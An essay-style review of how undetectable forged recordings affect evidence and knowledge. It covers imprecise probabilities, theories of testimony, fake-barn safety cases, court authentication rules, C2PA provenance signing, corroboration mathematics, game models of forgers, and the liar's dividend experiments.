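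Elga considers several ways out. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, but this brings back the precision that imprecise credences were supposed to avoid. The midpoint also depends on which range is used. Halfway between 18% and 92% is 55%, but halfway between the two forgery rates is 25.5%, which leads to 30%. In a later correction, Elga accepts an example from Sarah Moss in which someone who follows the midpoint rule makes a set of bets that no Bayesian with precise credences would make. Another way out is for the range to narrow after each choice, so that refusing Bet A would raise the bottom of the range to 60%. By the same rule, a person who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather.

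Judging the sequence as a whole seems more promising. Maximin then recommends taking both bets, since a certain $5 is better than the worst expected result of taking either one or neither. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has already refused Bet A, accepting or refusing Bet B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered A. It would be strange if she were rationally required to take B after refusing A, but free to refuse B if nobody had offered A.

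Chandler and others found imprecise decision rules that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that one such rule gives counterintuitive results elsewhere. Moss argues in later work that defenders of imprecise credences have more arguments available than they usually use, because rules of rationality can apply to the whole set of probabilities and not just to each member. Other defenders deny that refusing both bets is irrational.

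Elga shows that an evaluator with a range of probabilities cannot safely treat each decision in isolation. Elga also concludes that the range is the wrong thing to believe, but that does not follow. Although Sally's past refusal may be irrelevant to what Bet B will pay, someone who expects many such choices has a good reason to adopt a policy beforehand. A newsroom that handles hundreds of doubtful clips can do this more easily than Sally can.

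### Ranges that never narrow

A set of priors can be so wide that evidence has no effect on it, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. If the probabilities for a hypothesis cover everything from 0 to 100%, they still do after any ordinary piece of evidence, because Bayes' rule leaves 0 and 100% unchanged and only moves the values between them.

Whether this happens to the evaluator depends on the limits set on the forgery rate. If the rate is between 1% and 50%, incriminating clips from independent sources raise the lowest probability of the bribe from 18% after one clip to 99% after ten. If the evaluator also allows that all the clips might be forged, the lowest probability stays at the original 10%, however many clips arrive.

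Audits could run into the same problem. Suppose one committee member is certain that ε is 50%. An auditor then checks 300 random clips and finds no forgeries. If ε were 50%, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. But because the member was certain, Bayes' rule leaves their estimate unchanged, and the committee's range for ε still reaches 50%. One proposal is to expel members who assigned such a tiny probability to the observed result, but nobody has worked out exactly when expulsion is justified.

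Walley answers that total ignorance is a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn, but that someone who starts with an only slightly narrower set of opinions can learn well. For instance, suppose each member of the set is an initial opinion about ε that carries as much weight as two audited clips, and that the members' mean rates cover everything between 0 and 100%. After 300 clean audits, every member's mean is below 2 in 302, or 0.7%. One incriminating clip of the kind audited would then raise the probability of the bribe to at least 94% for every member.

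But the choice of two clips is not based on evidence. If the initial opinions had the weight of 20 clips, the guarantee after the same audit would fall from 94% to 64%. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma this creates for people who adopted sets of probabilities so that their beliefs would reflect only the evidence. New evidence does not narrow the wide sets, and avoiding those sets seems to require assumptions that the evidence does not support. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is quite general, but Seamus Bradley replies that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it.

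The inertia objection therefore holds against a set that includes every prior the evidence has not strictly ruled out. It is weaker against a set containing only weak priors, because a large enough audit will outweigh them. If no audit is available and the forgeries are perfect, a range for ε that does not narrow may be correct, since a Bayesian with a single prior could not determine the rate from more unaudited clips either.

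## Whether possible forgery undermines testimony and recordings

When most people hear that a train is late or watch a clip of a flood, they believe it without ever estimating a forgery rate. Philosophers disagree about what entitles them to do so, and whether they are still entitled to do so once undetectable forgeries exist.

### Two views of testimony

Reductionists think a listener needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker. David Hume held that people believe witnesses because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argues that a listener should also monitor each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, even if most of this monitoring is unconscious.

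Non-reductionists think a listener is justified in believing a speaker unless there is a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens that justification. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and believe others. Children who demanded proof of honesty before believing anyone would never learn enough to assess it. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), objects to Hume that hardly anyone has personally checked enough reports to show that testimony is reliable, and that most of what passes for checking relies on other people's reports. Tyler Burge argues that an intelligible message presented as true seems to come from a rational source, and that people may accept it unless they have stronger reasons not to.

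Perfect forgeries are a problem for reductionists. Listening closely to a perfectly cloned voice on the phone won't reveal that it is fake, and past experience is a poor guide if the reports people checked were mostly ones that nobody had a reason to fake. A reductionist has to look for other grounds, such as the number the call came from and what the caller stands to gain.

Possible forgery seems to be less of a problem for non-reductionists, because the mere possibility of deception is not a defeater. Anyone could be lying, yet nearly all philosophers agree that testimony can provide knowledge. Not knowing the forgery rate, ε, is also not evidence that it is high.

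But even an unlikely possibility of forgery can greatly weaken evidence. Suppose a viewer of the bribery clip thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody forges clips and a 10% chance that forgers supply a fifth of them. The mean rate is 2%, and only the mean matters for a single item. With the earlier figures, the chance that the official took a bribe is then about 50%, compared with 91% if the viewer could rule out forgery. The viewer has lost most of the justification for believing the clip, even though they think there are probably no forgers.

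The same viewer can keep trusting clips in which no bribe appears. In the example, at a forgery rate of 2%, only about 1% of those clips are forged, compared with 48% of the bribery clips. The same information about forgers is therefore a serious defeater for a bribery clip but a negligible one for the others. Non-reductionists can keep trusting everyday reports by default, but for incriminating or sensational ones they will probably need much the same grounds as reductionists do.

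### Whether the fakes have to exist

Harris asks when fakes deprive a true belief of warrant, which is whatever else the belief needs to count as knowledge. One answer is that convincing fakes of the relevant kind must actually exist. Harris describes a genuine video of a politician using a slur that comes out just before an election. No fakes of this kind exist, but the politician's opponents were about to make one and cancelled the plan when the real video appeared. A viewer could very easily have fallen for a fake, which seems to matter even though none existed.

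Another answer, that the ability to make fakes is enough to undermine testimony and recordings, seems too sceptical, because people have always been able to lie and many can edit photographs convincingly. If everyone had software for faking videos but no one was tempted to use it, videos would still be trustworthy.

Harris concludes that whether possible forgery undermines testimony and recordings depends on how prone an environment is to contain relevant, convincing fakes, which in turn depends on people's motives as well as their abilities. Buyers on a used-car lot have trouble learning about the cars from the dealer because the dealer has a reason to lie. Fakes must also be able to reach people. Fake barns in inaccessible bunkers would not undermine anyone's knowledge of other barns.

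This propensity is close to the chance that a forger would supply such an item if the hypothesis were false, which is the quantity that weakens the item in the likelihood ratio. But Harris mainly treats the propensity as a fact about the environment, whereas ε reflects what the evaluator knows. A viewer could therefore lose warrant because of forgers they had never heard of, and someone who cannot estimate the propensity may be unable to tell whether they have warrant.

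### Fake barns and safe beliefs

Alvin Goldman published the best-known example of this problem in 1976, and credited it to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through countryside full of barn façades that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but many philosophers deny that he knows, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. (Some studies have found that people are willing to say he does know.)

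A common explanation is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers define "easily" using possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one. In Duncan Pritchard's recent version, a belief is unsafe if, in some close world, the same basis leads the person to a false belief.

*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) gives digital versions of the example. In one, Derek, a radiologist, examines a patient's scan and correctly concludes that there is no tumour. He does not know that a hacker has added fake tumours to every other scan in the batch. In another, Casey watches only genuine videos, but YouTube's recommendations could easily have led her to indistinguishable deepfakes. Matthews argues that neither has knowledge, for the same reason that Henry lacks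 it. The first case draws on a real test in which radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90% of the time. After a warning, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with fake tumours.

The hacker in Derek's example only adds tumours, and so never makes a sick patient look healthy. This lowers the chance of a clean scan by the same proportion for healthy and sick patients, so a clean scan is exactly as strong evidence of health as it would be without the hacker. If Derek had seen a tumour, the scan would have been weaker evidence of illness. His belief may still be unsafe, depending on whether reading a clean scan and reading a doctored one count as using the same basis. The example would be more convincing if the hacker removed tumours.

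Matthews then reduces the number of fakes to one doctored scan in the batch, or one deepfake among the videos Casey might have watched. The chance of encountering it is small, but Pritchard measures how close a possible world is by its similarity to ours, not by its probability. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, yet a world in which it wins differs from ours only in how a few balls fall. A world in which Casey watches the single deepfake can likewise be close enough to make the belief unsafe. Since the real internet resembles this second version of the cases, Matthews concludes that Pritchard's account leads to scepticism about knowledge from online videos in general.

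Matthews seems wrong to think that a single façade would be too remote to threaten Henry's knowledge. Matthews's reason is that removing the other façades makes Henry's surroundings very different from the original case, but closeness should be measured from the world the believer is actually in. One façade on Henry's road is as close to him as one doctored scan is to Derek.

The general conclusion is also too strong. A sophisticated deepfake somewhere online makes a viewer's belief unsafe only if the viewer could easily have formed a false belief from it on the same basis. That may well be true of someone who learns of political scandals from anonymous accounts, but it is much less plausible for someone watching a friend's video of a birthday party.

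### High credence without knowledge

Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery should be 99.9999% confident that it will lose. On Pritchard's account, they still don't know this before the draw, because a world in which the ticket wins is so similar to the actual one. They can learn that it lost by reading the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more than once in a million times. On this view, a very high credence (degree of belief) is not enough for knowledge.

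The same can happen with a clip. Suppose a viewer starts at even odds and sees a clip with a likelihood ratio of 450, the earlier figure for a common item when forgers supply one in a thousand. The viewer should be 99.8% confident that the official took a bribe. Suppose the clip is genuine, but the official nearly refused the envelope, and a rival had a perfect forgery ready to post if that happened. The viewer could easily have formed the same belief from the fake, and it would have been false. The belief is therefore unsafe, although 99.8% was the right level of confidence given what the viewer knew.

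The reverse is possible too. A viewer may have good reason to think that up to half of all clips are forged when in fact nobody nearby has the means or motive to forge any. The belief that the bribe happened might then be safe, but the viewer should not be confident that it did.

Matthews suggests that John Greco's account could avoid general scepticism about videos. Greco requires only that beliefs formed through an ability are almost always true across the relevant range of circumstances. On this account, Derek and Casey lack knowledge when nearly everything around them is fake, but have it when there is a single fake. This makes the frequency of forgeries matter again, so whether a viewer knows something can depend on a rate that nobody can learn. Greco could accept this, since a person may know something without being able to show that they know it.

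Bets and medical decisions seem to depend on credence rather than knowledge. A viewer who is 99.8% confident has no reason to change a bet after learning that some philosophers would not call this knowledge. Learning about the rival's forgery would give the viewer a reason, because it is new information about how the clip might have been made.

### Whether recordings keep speakers honest

Forged recordings could also weaken testimony that involves no recording. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that people can trust each other's word partly because a recording might expose a lie. In 1974, for example, after denying for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, Richard Nixon had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation.

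Rini thinks the possibility of a recording matters even more, because it gives people a reason to be careful about what they say. After firing FBI director James Comey in 2017, Donald Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared, and Trump later said he had not made any. Rini argues that the threat ended up supporting Comey's account, because Comey gave it knowing that Trump might have recorded him.

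If anyone can fabricate a recording, viewers have to trust whoever made it, much as they would a witness. Rini fears that recordings will then stop providing an independent check on testimony, and that people may soon have little reason to trust what strangers tell them.

How serious this is depends partly on how much value recordings lose. At a forgery rate of 5%, the common item in the earlier table still had a likelihood ratio of 17.8. A recording that strong would raise the probability that a speaker had lied from 10% to 66%, which should still deter many liars. It also depends on who made the recording. Nixon's tape came from a system he had installed, so he could hardly have blamed a forger. Forgery would be easier to allege in Rini's other example. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, of sexual harassment and released a recording from her phone.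 Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his. Few people believed him and he soon resigned, but the same reply would be more plausible now that software can clone a voice.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that viewers have always had to trust other people when they rely on recordings. The argument draws on Sanford Goldberg's account of instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even though no single person vouches for the temperature. Viewers similarly rely on the practice of filming, editing and distributing videos. Dominic Lopes argues that photography kept its credibility after digital editing became easy because news and forensic organisations treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it.

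On Habgood-Coote's view, deepfakes somewhat worsen the imperfect practice of using recordings as evidence. People already mislead each other with selective edits, altered playback speeds and old footage presented as new. Habgood-Coote also suggests that testimony may not need to rest on recordings, because people can check witnesses' accounts against each other.

This explains well why people can trust a photograph in a careful newspaper. It works less well for an anonymous clip, since the person who posts it may have no professional reputation to lose. Diamantis and colleagues add that most people in a lawsuit are not professional videographers and may have strong reasons to cheat. Norms and institutions were also never the only reason to trust recordings, since even anonymous footage had some credibility when convincing fakes were expensive to make.

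### Why answers to Descartes do not rescue recordings

In 1641 René Descartes imagined that a powerful demon might be deceiving him about everything he perceived. Modern philosophers have several replies to this scepticism about the external world. Diamantis and colleagues argue that three of these replies fail when applied to recordings once undetectable fakes are common.

The first, called dogmatism, holds that perception justifies belief unless there is specific evidence against it. The mere possibility of a demon does not defeat that justification because there is no evidence of one, but there is plenty of evidence that deepfakes exist, including news reports.

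The second reply is that a real world is the best explanation of our experience. It easily explains why stop signs look red every day and to nearly everyone, whereas a demon would need a convoluted reason to arrange this. Forgery is easier to explain, since a forger may just want to win a lawsuit.

The third reply relies on safety. A world controlled by a demon would be extremely different from the one we think we live in, so ordinary perceptual beliefs are safe. A world in which a particular video is fake may differ very little from ours. Fake recordings can also contradict each other, while the usual version of the demon produces a consistent illusion.

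These arguments show that recordings need more support than perception does, but a recording can still be strong evidence if forgeries are rare enough. Forgery is a greater worry in court, because each side chooses which recordings to present and may benefit greatly from a fake. The forgery rate among those recordings could therefore be high even if it is low among videos in general.

Diamantis and colleagues nevertheless think trials can cope, because courts have always had to deal with lies, which also take no effort to make. An eleventh-century court might order an accused person to carry a hot iron, then inspect the burns for a sign of divine judgment. Modern trials instead let each side challenge the other's evidence and give jurors context for judging it. Diamantis and colleagues recommend treating recordings more like testimony, so that jurors judge a video partly by what they learn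 about the people behind it. This reverses Rini's view that recordings support trust in testimony.

This protection has limits. People are poor at recognising liars, as the article acknowledges, so the protection has to come mostly from facts that questioning and investigation bring out. Those facts may be missing if one side cannot afford to investigate or if only the forger knows them. Recordings are especially useful when there is no good witness, as with a security camera in an empty shop. Trials could continue without reliable recordings, as they did for centuries, but they might well reach the wrong verdict more often.

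### What American courts are doing

Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, also thinks courts can handle deepfakes without new rules. On this account, jurors start with a "base rate" of trust in each kind of evidence, which depends on how common forgery is and therefore partly on how hard it is. People accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare. Printed letterheads were once harder to forge than handwriting, but cheap colour printing made them easier.

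Courts have similarly changed how they treat photographs. At first they admitted photographs as illustrations of what a witness had seen, and the witness vouched for their accuracy. Surveillance cameras often recorded events that nobody saw, so courts developed a "silent witness" theory, under which they admit a recording if the process that made it was reliable enough. Cheng suggests that if deepfakes become pervasive, courts could return to relying on the witness, and that jurors' base rates "will simply adjust".

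But jurors have no obvious way to adjust to the correct rate, since they can learn little from exposed fakes about how common perfect forgeries are. Cheng mainly worries that polarised jurors will assume wildly different base rates and have no sources that they all trust. Jurors who rely on different news sources could easily disagree this much about forged recordings too, which makes it harder to be confident that adjustment will solve the problem.

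Current federal law requires little to authenticate a recording. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Cheng describes several proposals to require more. Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm would require a suspected fake's value as evidence to outweigh its prejudicial effect, Rebecca Delfino would have the judge decide whether the evidence is authentic, and John LaMonaca would require corroboration.

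The committee that drafts changes to these rules has prepared a more limited option, a possible Rule 901(c) for items that one side alleges were fabricated with generative AI (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fabricated. If they did, the other side would have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone who recognises the scene would ordinarily not be enough at this second stage, because that person might sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

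The first requirement would prevent people from challenging any genuine video without evidence. It would also make perfect forgeries difficult to challenge, because the challenger would need evidence from outside the recording, such as proof that the official was in another city. Without such evidence, the existing low standard would apply.

The explanatory note to the draft says that a broad claim of "deepfake" is not enough. It cites a 2019 appeals court decision that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Requiring that connection is a sensible way to stop lawyers from casting doubt on everything. But how often people forge a given kind of item affects how much weight each one deserves as evidence, so applying the requirement strictly could keep relevant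 information from jurors.

The second requirement, that an item be more likely than not authentic, could also depend on the forgery rate, which nobody knows. In the bribery example, 52% of the incriminating clips are genuine if forgers supply 2% of all clips, but only about 41% are genuine if forgers supply 3%. A judge with only these background figures would admit the clip at the 2% rate and exclude it at the 3% rate.

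The committee also drafted Rule 707, which covers evidence that a party openly presents as the product of AI, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. If no expert testified about it, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. After public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 so that the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert.

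Neither draft is in force. At the May meeting, the committee decided that deepfakes did not yet justify changing Rule 901, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with them. According to Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, the committee's AI survey included nearly 1,000 judges. Disputes about deepfakes therefore still seem rare in federal courts, though an unknown number of forgeries may go unchallenged.

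The committee planned to ask technologists and lawyers in October whether either rule was needed. That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause problems for American courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But new rules look unlikely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

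## Corroboration, provenance and forgers who adapt

If examining an item cannot reveal whether it is forged, an evaluator can still look for other evidence on the same question or check the record of where the item came from. Forgers can tamper with both. They also decide how much to forge based partly on how readily people believe them.

### Agreement between sources

In the simplest case, where the honest process never errs and forgers always incriminate the official, one clip has a likelihood ratio of 20 if ε is 5%. If three accounts each post a clip of the same bribe and the official is innocent, all three clips must be forgeries. If the accounts are independent, the probability of three forgeries is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so the three clips together have a likelihood ratio of 8,000.

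But one person might run all three accounts, and would then forge all of the clips or none. Write c for the chance of this. The probability of three incriminating clips of an innocent official is then

P(all three | H false) = cε + (1 − c)ε³

With c = 10%, this is 0.005 + 0.0001125, or about 0.0051. A guilty official would appear in three clips either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.0051, or about 196. An evaluator who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach a probability of 89% if the accounts were certain to be independent, but 16% if there were a 10% chance that they were not.

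More clips would hardly help. With n clips, the second term becomes (1 − c)εⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, but the first term stays at cε. The likelihood ratio can therefore never exceed 1/(cε), which is 200 in this example.

| Agreeing clips | Certainly independent | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 336 | 138 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,603 | 196 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1,976 | 200 |
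| Ceiling | none | 2,000 | 200 |

If c is 10%, a fourth clip raises the ratio by only 2%. Evidence that lowered c to 5% would nearly double the ratio, to 382. So after two or three clips, it is usually better to investigate who posted them than to look for more.

The formula may even be too generous, because it assumes that someone who secretly runs three accounts is no more likely to be a forger than anyone else. If such a person forges half the time, the first term rises to 0.05 and the three clips are worth no more than one. (Uncertainty about the forgery rate also weakens agreement, even between sources that have never had any contact.)

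Earman's independent witnesses could therefore establish a miracle only if a conspiracy among them to report it falsely were less probable than the miracle.

Technical checks have the same problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that two detectors trained on the same data, or two records from the same issuer, may share a weakness, and recommends assessing such signals as a group. Treating them as independent evidence could count one mistake several times.

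Corroboration is strongest when a forger could have faked it only by controlling a separate source. One person can make three fake videos in an afternoon, but faking a matching withdrawal in the contractor's bank records would require access to the bank. Corroboration is weaker when the forger could have known the matching fact beforehand. If a clip shows the official in a restaurant on an evening when their public diary placed them there, the match adds little, since any competent forger would have read the diary. A match with a fact that came out only after the clip did would be much harder to arrange.

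### How signed provenance works

Provenance often depends on trusting someone's account of where an item came from. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body Microsoft helped found. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

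A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with statements about how the file was made and edited, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A viewer's software checks that the signature is valid, that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted ones, and that the hash still matches the file. C2PA (2025) also keeps a list of trusted services that certify when a signature was made.

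Removing a manifest is easy, so Young and colleagues recommend adding an invisible watermark that leads to a stored copy. They examined 60 combinations of results a checker might get from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (codes computed from a file's approximate appearance). Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 involved a valid manifest whose hash matched the file exactly.

A forger who can imitate every pixel of a genuine clip cannot sign the copy without the signing key, so signatures can distinguish genuine clips from forgeries that look identical.

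A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with access to the key signed it. It does not prove that the scene was real. A forger could use a signing camera to film a deepfake playing on a good screen, or actors staging the bribe. In either case the signature would be valid, and the manifest would correctly show that the camera had recorded the clip.

The manifest's statements may also be false if someone has tampered with the device. The owner of an ordinary computer can usually modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence unless its keys and signing software run in protected hardware.

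PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how a Nikon camera signed an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. Nikon suspended its signing service, but photographers who had already installed certificates could keep signing as long as they did not connect the camera to Nikon's cloud. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the company then revoked every certificate. Online validation tools still accepted images from cameras with revoked certificates.

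Signatures can also discredit genuine images. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool signs a truthful record that AI modified the image, and a website may reduce this to a label that makes the whole photograph look fake. They suggest showing viewers the original and marking the part that changed.

### When a missing signature counts as evidence

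A missing signature changes the odds that an item is forged by a factor of

chance that a forged item arrives unsigned / chance that a genuine one does

If hardly anyone signs anything, genuine and forged clips are both almost certain to be unsigned, so a missing signature is barely evidence of forgery. In the bribery example with a forgery rate of 2%, 48% of the incriminating clips were forgeries. If no forgeries were signed, signing 2% of the genuine clips would raise the forged share among unsigned clips to 49%, and signing 95% of them would raise it to 95%.

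Signing is still closer to the first case for most recordings. Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA support to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). PetaPixel's reviewers spent two weeks using a browser extension that displays the records and found it mostly useless, because so few images had any. Google has since added support to its Pixel 10 phone. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* calls 2025 a turning point, though the organisation exists to promote the standard. In January 2026 Young and colleagues still expected checks on most files to find no usable record.

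This could change quickly. As California's law stood that January, from 2027 large platforms would have to let users inspect provenance records, and from 2028 makers of new recording devices would have to offer them. In the meantime, a signature may fail for administrative reasons. DigiCert (2026), which issues certificates, warns that validators may stop trusting content signed under C2PA's interim list as they move to the official one.

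How suspicious a missing signature is depends on how often genuine items of the same kind and from the same kind of source are signed. It is suspicious in a photograph that supposedly came from a news agency that signs everything, but not in a clip from an anonymous leaker, who may have removed a record that could identify their phone. Young and colleagues worry that as signatures become common, people who film atrocities without equipment that can sign their footage will be disbelieved.

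By the same reasoning, a valid signature lowers the probability that a clip is forged. If half of genuine bribery clips and only 1% of forged ones had valid signatures, about 2% of signed clips would be forged. If forgers discovered a camera flaw and began signing a quarter of their clips, that share would rise to 32%.

### How common forgery becomes when forgers respond

So far we have assumed that the forgery rate is fixed, whether or not it is known. But forgers presumably forge more when they gain more from it. Game theorists study this kind of problem with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to trust.

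Suppose a forged bribery clip costs k to make and gains the forger v if people believe it, with v larger than k. There are plenty of potential forgers. Receivers cannot tell forged clips from genuine ones, so they accept a clip if the forged share is below some threshold s* and reject it if the share is above. The threshold depends on how harmful it would be to accept a forgery or reject a genuine clip. Suppose it is 20%.

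If receivers accept everything, each forgery earns v − k, so more people forge and the forged share climbs past 20%. Receivers then start rejecting clips. If they reject everything, each forgery loses k, so forgers give up, the share falls below 20%, and it makes sense to accept clips again. The only stable resting point is a forged share of 20%, where receivers are indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Forgers must be indifferent there too, so if p is the chance that a clip is believed, then

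pv = k, or p = k/v

If forging costs 1 and pays 100, people believe only one clip in a hundred at the resting point. If 1.1% of genuine clips show a bribe and these forgers make only bribe clips, the forgery rate ε at that point is only about 0.3% of all clips.

Cheaper forgery does not increase the forged share in this model. If k falls by half, the share stays at 20% and p falls by half. This harms honest people, whose genuine clips are believed less often. Better detectors may also achieve less than they seem to. If software removes the clumsy fakes, receivers become more trusting, and skilled forgers can produce more fakes until the share is back at 20%.

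*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) presents a related model from computer security, in which a defender protects a network with honeypots, decoy computers that look like ordinary ones. In one example, raising the share of decoys from 40% to 41% sharply improves the defender's results because attackers withdraw. Pawlick and Zhu then let the attacker detect deception some of the time. This can remove every equilibrium in which each side always does the same thing, and it sometimes leaves the deceiver better off.

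The prediction about forged clips may fail if there are few potential forgers, because the share may never reach the threshold and receivers can then safely accept everything. It also depends on receivers noticing when the share has passed the threshold, which is difficult if the forgeries are perfect. They may learn only from mistakes that come to light much later, and too much trust in the meantime could keep the share well above 20%. The game is therefore better used to choose a prior for ε than to replace an audit. An evaluator who knows that forgeries are cheap to make, profitable and widely believed has good reason to expect a lot of them, even without having caught any.

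### What audits and penalties change

Now suppose an auditor checks each clip with probability a before anyone decides whether to believe it. The audit always exposes a forgery, and the forger then pays a penalty F. Forgers break even when

(1 − a)pv = k + aF

With the same costs as before, auditing 5% of clips without a penalty leaves p at about 1%. Adding a penalty of 900 raises p to 48%, so people can believe unaudited clips far more often before forgery becomes profitable. The forged share is still 20%.

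Enough auditing stops forgery altogether, because forging is unprofitable once the audit rate a exceeds (v − k)/(v + F), even if people believe every unaudited clip. With no penalty (F = 0), the auditor would have to check 99% of clips. A penalty of 900 reduces that to 9.9%, and a penalty of 9,900 reduces it to 1%.

If audits deter forgery, the auditor will find no forgeries and be tempted to save money by stopping. The forgers will then return, so the auditor has to commit to checking clips that are almost certainly genuine. Penalties also require someone to punish, so F is close to zero for an anonymous account that its owner can abandon and replace.

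### Genuine items can disappear too

In the game, genuine clips keep arriving whatever happens. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains why, in practice, they might not. Suppose buyers would pay $10,000 for a good used car and $2,000 for a bad one, a lemon, but cannot tell them apart. If half the cars are lemons, buyers will offer at most $6,000. Owners who value their good cars at $8,000 then won't sell, so only lemons remain on the market and the price drops to $2,000.

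The comparison with Akerlof's lemons is close, except that his lemons exist whatever the price, while forgers make new fakes when they expect to gain from them. An employee with a genuine clip of a bribe might value being believed as much as a forger does, but has to risk something to release it. At the resting point without audits, the expected benefit of posting a clip is pv, which equals k. The employee will therefore release the clip only if they give up less by doing so than a forger gives up to make one. That is unlikely if the employee could lose their job and a forger needs only an hour with some software.

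If such people stay silent, the share of clips that are forged rises, and receivers become even less willing to believe the remaining clips. Incriminating clips could end up almost worthless as evidence even though many officials take bribes and many employees have recordings of it. Akerlof made a similar point about dishonest sellers, who harm the customers they cheat and also drive honest sellers out of business.

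Audits with penalties also help here. With 5% of clips checked and a penalty of 900, people would believe a genuine clip about 51% of the time, so the employee would accept a cost of up to 51 instead of 1. Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names as remedies for uncertainty about the quality of used goods. A news organisation that investigates a leak and publishes it under its own name does something similar.

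### The liar's dividend

People caught on genuine recordings can benefit from the existence of forgeries by claiming that the recordings are fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

A guilty official can get part of the liar's dividend without lying. In the bribery example, a forgery rate of 2% lowers the chance of guilt to 50% before the official has commented. A denial should add little for a Bayesian who has already allowed for this. If innocent officials always called such clips fake and guilty ones did so 80% of the time, a denial would lower the chance of guilt from 50% to 44%, but silence would prove guilt. Guilty officials would soon learn to always deny, and a denial would then be no evidence. Real viewers may respond differently, particularly if they had not thought about forgery until the official mentioned it.

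Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response that called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

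Two of the experiments compared video with transcripts of the same clips. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each response raised support relative to silence.

| Scandal presented as | "Hard to know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
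| Video, November 2022 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

The effects for text are modest but would matter in an election. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

It is less clear that this happened because people doubted the story. Most of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the last one, which used a more precise question, the share of participants who thought the politician "really said" the words fell from 44% to about 36%.

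Schiff and colleagues also compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial, using text alone. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim than after the apology, but the difference between the claim and the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. The dividend may therefore depend less on modern forgery than its name suggests, since politicians have always been able to deny things. Alternatively, plain denials may work better now because everyone has heard of fake news.

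The weaker results for video suggest that in 2021 and 2022 people still thought video was hard to fake. But the wording of the politicians' denials also differed, because they called a video a deepfake, which implies that someone deliberately made it, and only called a written story untrue.

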